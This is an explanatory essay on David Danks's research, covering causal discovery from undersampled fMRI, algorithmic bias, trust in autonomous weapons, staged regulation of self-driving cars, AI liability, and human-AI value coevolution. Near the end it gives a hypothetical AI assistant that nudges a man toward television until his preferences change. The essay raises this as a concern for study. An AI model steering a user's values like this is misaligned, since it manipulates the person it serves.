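Functional MRI (fMRI) scans measure changes in blood flow and oxygen, typically every one to three seconds. Abavisani and colleagues note that the underlying brain activity is thought to occur on a timescale of about a tenth of a second, so a scan every two seconds could capture only one causal step in 20. For larger groups of neurons, it might capture every second step. Nobody knows the true rate, so methods that don't require it suit brain research.

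The *GRACE-C* paper applies its method to one set of real scans, from ten people at rest. The researchers first inferred a measured graph of seven brain regions using Granger causality, which counts one variable as a cause of another if its past values improve predictions of the other. The solver then corrected this graph to the nearest one that undersampling could produce, and found 23 causal graphs that would produce the corrected graph. Seven variables allow more than 500 trillion graphs, so the solver narrowed the possibilities greatly. But all 23 depend on that single correction, and a different correction might have led to a different set. The researchers had no known true graph to compare them to, so they left experts to choose the most reasonable one.

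Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming*, dealt with this weakness by keeping all the solutions that are nearly as good as the best, about 50 in their tests. Their method, RnR, also requires the number of arrows to fall in a range that earlier fMRI studies make plausible. It can take the output of another causal discovery algorithm and correct it for undersampling. On simulated scans, this raised the F1 scores of established methods by 12% on average. The F1 score measures accuracy by combining the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that are reported. Simulated scans one second apart lost little information. When the scans were two or three seconds apart, the established methods did worse, but RnR did not.

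In the paper's introduction, the researchers promise a test on real scans of macaque brains, but the results they report are for simulated data. They also assume that a user can identify the best graph in the set, which is easy in a simulation but much harder with a patient.

The National Institute of Mental Health supports this research through a grant to Georgia State University, with Plis as principal investigator. The grant began in August 2021 and provided $309,453 in 2022, according to NIH's *CRCNS* record. The research aims to find causal connections at the timescale of brain activity rather than that of the scanner, and to combine different kinds of scan. The papers from 2022, 2023 and 2025 all acknowledge the grant. They develop methods that Danks's schizophrenia research for the institute needs, but they do not report findings about the illness.

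### Assumptions the data cannot check

The main objection to causal discovery is that correlations alone never establish a cause. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), a comparison of several algorithms, states that learning causal models from data "always relies on some underlying assumptions". *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021), a survey of the field, calls the step from structure to causality an "assumptive leap". One such assumption, faithfulness, is that causal effects do not cancel exactly, because effects that did would not show up in the data. The undersampling methods also assume that the data include every common cause of any two recorded variables.

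Solovyeva and colleagues call this second assumption relatively innocuous because it applies at the timescale on which the causes act and does not require measurements that fast. Their reply works well for causes that are hidden only because they act between measurements, but not for a brain region that the scan omits and that drives two recorded regions. ION allows for such hidden causes, and Hyttinen and colleagues planned to extend their method to handle them.

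A better defense is that these algorithms return every graph that fits, so scientists can see what the data leave undecided and use other knowledge to choose. This agrees with *Causal discovery algorithms* (Malinsky and Danks, 2018), a guide for users that places the algorithms within a larger "pipeline" of research. Still, the set of graphs is complete only if the algorithms' assumptions hold, and more definite answers require stronger assumptions. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that identifies the entire causal structure from undersampled data by using later measurements of a variable as stand-ins for its unmeasured values. Since A and B can produce the same data whether they affect only each other or only themselves, any such method must rule out one of these possibilities in advance.

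Simulations give only limited help with this objection, because researchers usually generate data that satisfies the assumptions. The scans of people at rest can't settle it either. A stronger test would be to change the activity of one brain region and see whether the inferred graph correctly predicts what happens in the others.

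## Arguments and advice on trust, bias and the governance of AI

Danks's work on AI ethics is mostly about when people should rely on an algorithm, what standard it should meet, and who should pay when it fails. A doctor faces a similar decision about whether to rely on a causal graph to treat a patient. An experiment on one brain region could show whether the graph is right, but not whether the doctor should rely on it.

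### Five sources of algorithmic bias

Danks wrote *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) with Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon and his main co-author on bias and regulation. They used "bias" neutrally, to mean any deviation from a standard, although people usually call an algorithm biased as an accusation. The standard may be statistical, legal or moral, and an algorithm can meet one while violating another. They noted that women held 7.8% of US jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% of those in speech and language pathology. Both figures are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on how it came about and on what the distribution ought to be.

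Standards can also conflict. Danks told The Cavalier Daily in 2026 that a self-driving car may endanger speeding human drivers around it by keeping to the speed limit. Its designers may have to choose between the legal speed and the safest one.

Danks and London distinguished five sources of bias. The training data may be unrepresentative. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh will learn Pittsburgh's driving customs, which is a bias if the maker intends the car for the whole country but not if it never leaves the city. The algorithm may use information that it shouldn't, such as a characteristic that the law forbids it to consider. If that characteristic helps with prediction, though, ignoring it may create a statistical bias. The algorithm's processing may also be biased, often on purpose. For example, designers might give an autonomous weapon a module that stops it from firing near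 a UNESCO-protected site, even at people it has identified as enemy combatants.

Other biases come from how people use a system. A system developed at a research hospital may work badly at a rural clinic, where the patients are different and the resources it was designed to use are missing. People may also misinterpret the output. Regression, a standard way of predicting one variable from others, generally gives an effect some weight in predicting its own cause. For example, bad sleep helps predict whether someone drank coffee the evening before, but anyone who interprets the weight on sleep as causal strength will conclude that bad sleep causes coffee drinking.

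Some biases are useful. If the first three patients to receive a treatment all recover, the unbiased estimate of the recovery rate is 100%. An algorithm that adds one imaginary recovery and one imaginary failure gives 80%. This method biases every estimate towards 50%, but with so few patients it will often be nearer the truth. One bias can also offset another. If designers know that their data underrepresent some group, they can skew the processing the other way to compensate. And if an algorithm will help allocate health care, they may deliberately train it on the distribution they think is just, because training it on the actual records would perpetuate an unjust one.

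Under this analysis, a company accused of discrimination must say which standard its system meets and defend that choice. It cannot excuse itself by replying that every algorithm is biased by some standard. Danks and London left open whether an employer's algorithm may use gender as a proxy for a correlated trait that is relevant to job performance but hard to measure.

Danks and London believed that their five sources of algorithmic bias covered the vast majority of cases, but they did not count cases. Their argument can show that "biased" is ambiguous and that removing one bias may create another. Only data could show which sources do the most harm, or whether a particular correction helps the people it is meant to help.

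### Trusting an autonomous weapon

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff and Danks argued that an autonomous weapon qualifies for neither the trust soldiers place in a rifle nor the trust they place in one another. Soldiers trust a rifle because it does the same thing every time. They trust one another in situations nobody has trained for because they know what their comrades care about and why they act as they do.

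The weapons Roff and Danks had in mind choose and attack targets without a human operator, respond to changes in their surroundings and make plans. In their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they explained that such a weapon can do new things even in familiar surroundings, so soldiers cannot rely on its past behavior as they do with a rifle. Soldiers are also unlikely to know why it acts, since it need not have anything like human beliefs and desires. They therefore tend to trust a weapon less the more autonomous it is. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gave the example of someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing in advance what it will treat as hostile.

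The slides propose three remedies and suggest that armies may need all of them. A specialist could handle the weapon, as handlers do with military dogs. The whole unit could train with it, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armies could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them.

Some philosophers object that this is not trust, because only something that has emotions, or that we can hold responsible, can be trustworthy. They add that talk of trusting a machine diverts responsibility from the people who make and use it. Roff and Danks left themselves open to this objection when they wrote of understanding a weapon's "values, beliefs, and dispositions", although their slides deny that the weapon is a moral agent. But their argument still holds without those terms. To predict what the system will do in a new situation, a soldier has to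 know what it prioritizes, whether or not we call her reliance on it trust.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* raises a different objection, that unpredictability affects when and how armies may use these weapons but does not support a blanket conclusion about them. Danks's own advice is compatible with this. He told *Increment* that a person should be able to examine the weapon and its surroundings and decide whether to launch it, because it may be impossible to recall afterwards. This safeguard works better for a short mission than for one in which the weapon circles for hours while the situation below changes.

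Psychological research could test whether soldiers' trust works as Roff and Danks described. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, surveyed US service members and found that they trusted AI-enhanced technologies more when the systems were nonlethal, precise and under human supervision. The preference for precision is consistent with trust based on predictable behavior. A test of the deeper kind of trust would compare units that had trained with a weapon and knew its priorities with units that knew only its success rate, to see which were better at deciding when to rely on it. Measuring only how much the soldiers trusted the weapon would not be enough, because soldiers can trust a bad weapon.

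Danks applied the distinction more widely in a 2019 lecture, "The Value of Trustworthy AI". According to the abstract in AIES's *Invited talks* (2019), the right kind of trustworthiness depends on a person's goals and how she interacts with the system. Someone who wants a weather forecast may need only a system that has been accurate in the past, but someone who lets an AI agent spend her money also needs to know what it will prioritize when her instructions don't cover a situation. In UC San Diego's *How Trustworthy is AI?* (2025), Danks said we probably shouldn't trust many current systems. He was also concerned about AI that people don't know they are using, such as software in a car that might pass driving data to an insurer.

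### Staged approval for self-driving cars

Unpredictable behavior is also a problem for regulators. Traditional rules require a vehicle to perform well under defined conditions, such as a braking test. They require a human driver to pass a short test, on the assumption that she will then cope with roads she has never seen. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that neither approach works for self-driving cars. A driver using cruise control decides whether the road is suitable, but a self-driving car must recognize its circumstances itself, and nobody can list in advance all the circumstances it will meet.

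They saw a similar problem with new drugs, since researchers do not know exactly when or why a drug works, or everything that might alter its effects. They therefore proposed staged approval by a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which would approve a vehicle only for particular surroundings. A delivery truck that travels between fixed depots would need a new assessment before it could deliver to any address in a city, even if its hardware and software stayed the same.

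Testing would begin in simulations and on closed sites, where engineers vary the conditions to find out when the vehicle fails. It would then move to real roads under close control, starting in easy conditions and gradually adding harder ones. London and Danks gave little weight to claims that a car has driven two million miles without an accident, because the mileage does not show where the car drove. In the final stage, trained engineers would at first supervise the vehicle in uncontrolled conditions and log every intervention. The regulator could make companies disclose their data in confidence and could require changes even after approval.

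In 2023 Danks, the engineer Ufuk Topcu and two colleagues extended the idea to autonomous systems in general and called it dynamic certification. Approval would cover particular combinations of use and surroundings, and a system could move back to an earlier stage as well as forward. They also showed how designers could use mathematical models before building anything. In their example, a delivery drone must land on the spot whenever it loses its wireless connection, and it could hit a ground robot there. The designers do not know how likely the drone is to lose the connection or to regain it. If they assume that the two probabilities are equal, the model implies that the drone will deliver its package without such a collision at least about 93% of the time.

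If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers return to the model and might allow flights only where the probability of losing the connection is at most 15%. Elsewhere they could improve the drone's equipment or add signal towers. If the drone can safely land on rooftops, it can succeed in the model whatever the two probabilities are, though it may have to wait a long time. These guarantees hold for a simple grid on which the robot moves at random, and only testing can show how well they apply to a city.

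One objection to staged approval is that it would delay a technology that could save lives. London and Danks accepted that it would probably slow some development, but replied that the benefits probably outweigh the delay because, as with drugs, failures can kill and buyers cannot easily judge the risk. They did not estimate the benefits or the delay. Delay would lead to more deaths if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers and fewer if they are more dangerous. The right pace therefore depends on accident rates for both under similar conditions, and in 2018 London and Danks said that the relevant data did not yet exist.

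Consent is a harder problem, because patients agree to join a drug trial, but pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to be part of an experiment on public roads. London and Danks called this a legitimate concern, but answered that some learning there is unavoidable and that it is better to have a regulator who can stop it. This is a good argument against letting companies run the experiment unsupervised, but it does not show that the people exposed to the risk have accepted it.

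The United States still has no regulator of this kind. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and states decide where driverless services may operate. A proposal in San Francisco called "incrementalism" would have required robotaxi companies to pass standard performance tests before each expansion. Expansion did not happen that way in practice, and the companies withheld some operating data as commercially confidential, according to Policy@Manchester's *A future for autonomous vehicles in the UK* (2024). Dynamic certification is also still a research program. Levy (2026), in *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems*, describes a project led by Topcu's university that will explore it in shipboard firefighting and underwater mine clearance.

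### Advice to governments

Danks was also one of the first 27 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), appointed for a three-year term that began on April 15, 2022 (UC San Diego, 2022). NAIAC's remit included research strategy, the workforce, international cooperation and legal rights. His publications include *Fostering Responsible Computing Research*, a 2022 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Such reports are collective, so their conclusions can't be credited to him personally.

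It is hard to tell how much difference this advice made. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, thanked Danks for his input in its primer *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. A British defense training card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, summarizes his paper with Roff and says that concerns like theirs inform the military's 2024 directive on dependable AI. The card shows that people who train defense staff found the paper useful, but not that the paper changed the directive. Establishing influence would require drafts, minutes or the recollections of the officials involved.

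While he was on NAIAC, Danks said in a lecture that there was "an enormous amount of AI governance going on", according to UC San Diego's *Creating AI That Helps, Not Harms*. He pointed to professional norms, funding conditions, technical standards and a federal agency that investigates discrimination in hiring. In 2025 he told UC San Diego that "we have no regulation or governance". This was an exaggeration by his own earlier account. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

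Danks argued that safety rules do not hinder innovation. He said ample research showed that constraints increase it, and that good design takes a little longer at first but makes later development cheaper and faster. But constraints vary widely. A rule that makes engineers look for a better design may well help them, while a costly approval process may keep out small companies that can't afford it. London and Danks expected their regulator to slow some development. Their claim that the delay would be worthwhile is easier to defend than the claim that there would be none. Testing the second claim would require comparing similar companies under different rules and tracking what they produced.

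### Scapegoats, liability and legal persons

In the University of Virginia's *Q&A* in April 2026, Danks discussed responsibility for AI's mistakes. He described a radiologist who must sign off on every AI diagnosis but has no time to check any of them. The hospital can then blame her for errors she had no real chance to prevent. He said humans will become "the perpetual scapegoats" if this becomes the general solution.

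This argument is persuasive about signatures given without scrutiny, but human review can still be useful. A radiologist with enough time may catch errors that the system misses, and her liability gives her a reason to insist on that time. Danks himself wants a person to decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon. Researchers could test how much time a reviewer needs by inserting known errors into AI diagnoses and counting how many of those errors radiologists catch at different speeds.

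Danks would prefer developers to bear some of the liability, perhaps under existing product liability law. A company that did not want the liability could negotiate with its customers over who takes it on. But developers do not control how customers use their systems. If a hospital moves a diagnostic system to a clinic it was never intended for, the hospital may be more at fault than the developer, by Danks and London's own analysis. A powerful developer could also use contracts to push the liability onto small customers who know less about the system.

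Danks thought liability law might not be enough for systems that act in surprising ways without direct prompting. He suggested that some may need a form of legal personhood, as corporations have. An AI system could then carry insurance or own property that a court could seize to compensate people it harmed. He expected the first disputes to involve products such as home robots and self-driving cars, and thought society would have to settle the question within five to ten years.

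Personhood for AI systems could shield the companies it is meant to hold accountable. A developer might give each system a small fund, let it bear the blame for a serious accident, and keep the profits out of the victims' reach. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring adequate insurance and keeping the developer liable for the rest. But victims would then be paid through insurance and the developer's liability, neither of which requires the system to be a person. Danks himself mentioned a simpler possibility, separate insurance for self-driving cars. He offered personhood only tentatively, and he gave no reason in the interview to think it would compensate victims better.

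### Values that change along with AI

In his newest project, Danks is studying what he calls human-AI value coevolution. The UVA School of Data Science describes a possible feedback loop in which people shape AI systems to fit their values, the systems influence what people value, and people then shape the next systems accordingly. This problem would remain even if developers met every standard people now set for them. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds the work through an AI2050 Senior Fellowship, which provides $1 million over three years.

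Suppose an AI assistant suggests how a man might spend his free evenings. He would rather see his friends, but he accepts suggestions to watch television more readily because watching takes less effort. The assistant learns this and suggests television more often. After a year he has lost touch with his friends and now prefers television, so a developer who checked only whether the assistant matched his current preferences would find nothing wrong.

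This is why it may not be enough to align AI with present values. According to the project description, which Weinberg (2026) quotes in full in *Philosopher Among New AI2050 Senior Fellows*, current systems focus only on our present goals and needs, although earlier technologies have changed our values and AI probably will too. It is not obvious what developers should aim at instead. If they judge the assistant by the man's old values, they must also object to one that teaches him to love opera, but if they judge it by his new values, they will approve of any system that is good enough at changing people. Danks told The Cavalier Daily that he wanted the industry to make "products that fit us, rather than making us fit the products", but once the assistant has changed the man's values, the two also fit each other very well.

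The project is meant to produce a theory of how values and AI change together, as well as practical guidance for designers and governments. Argument can show that a feedback loop between values and AI is possible and why it would matter, but not how strong it is. A survey might find that heavy AI users care less about privacy, but this could be because using AI changed their values or because people who already cared less were more willing to use it. To find out which, researchers could randomly assign similar people to different AI systems, or to none, and measure their values before they start and again a year or more later.
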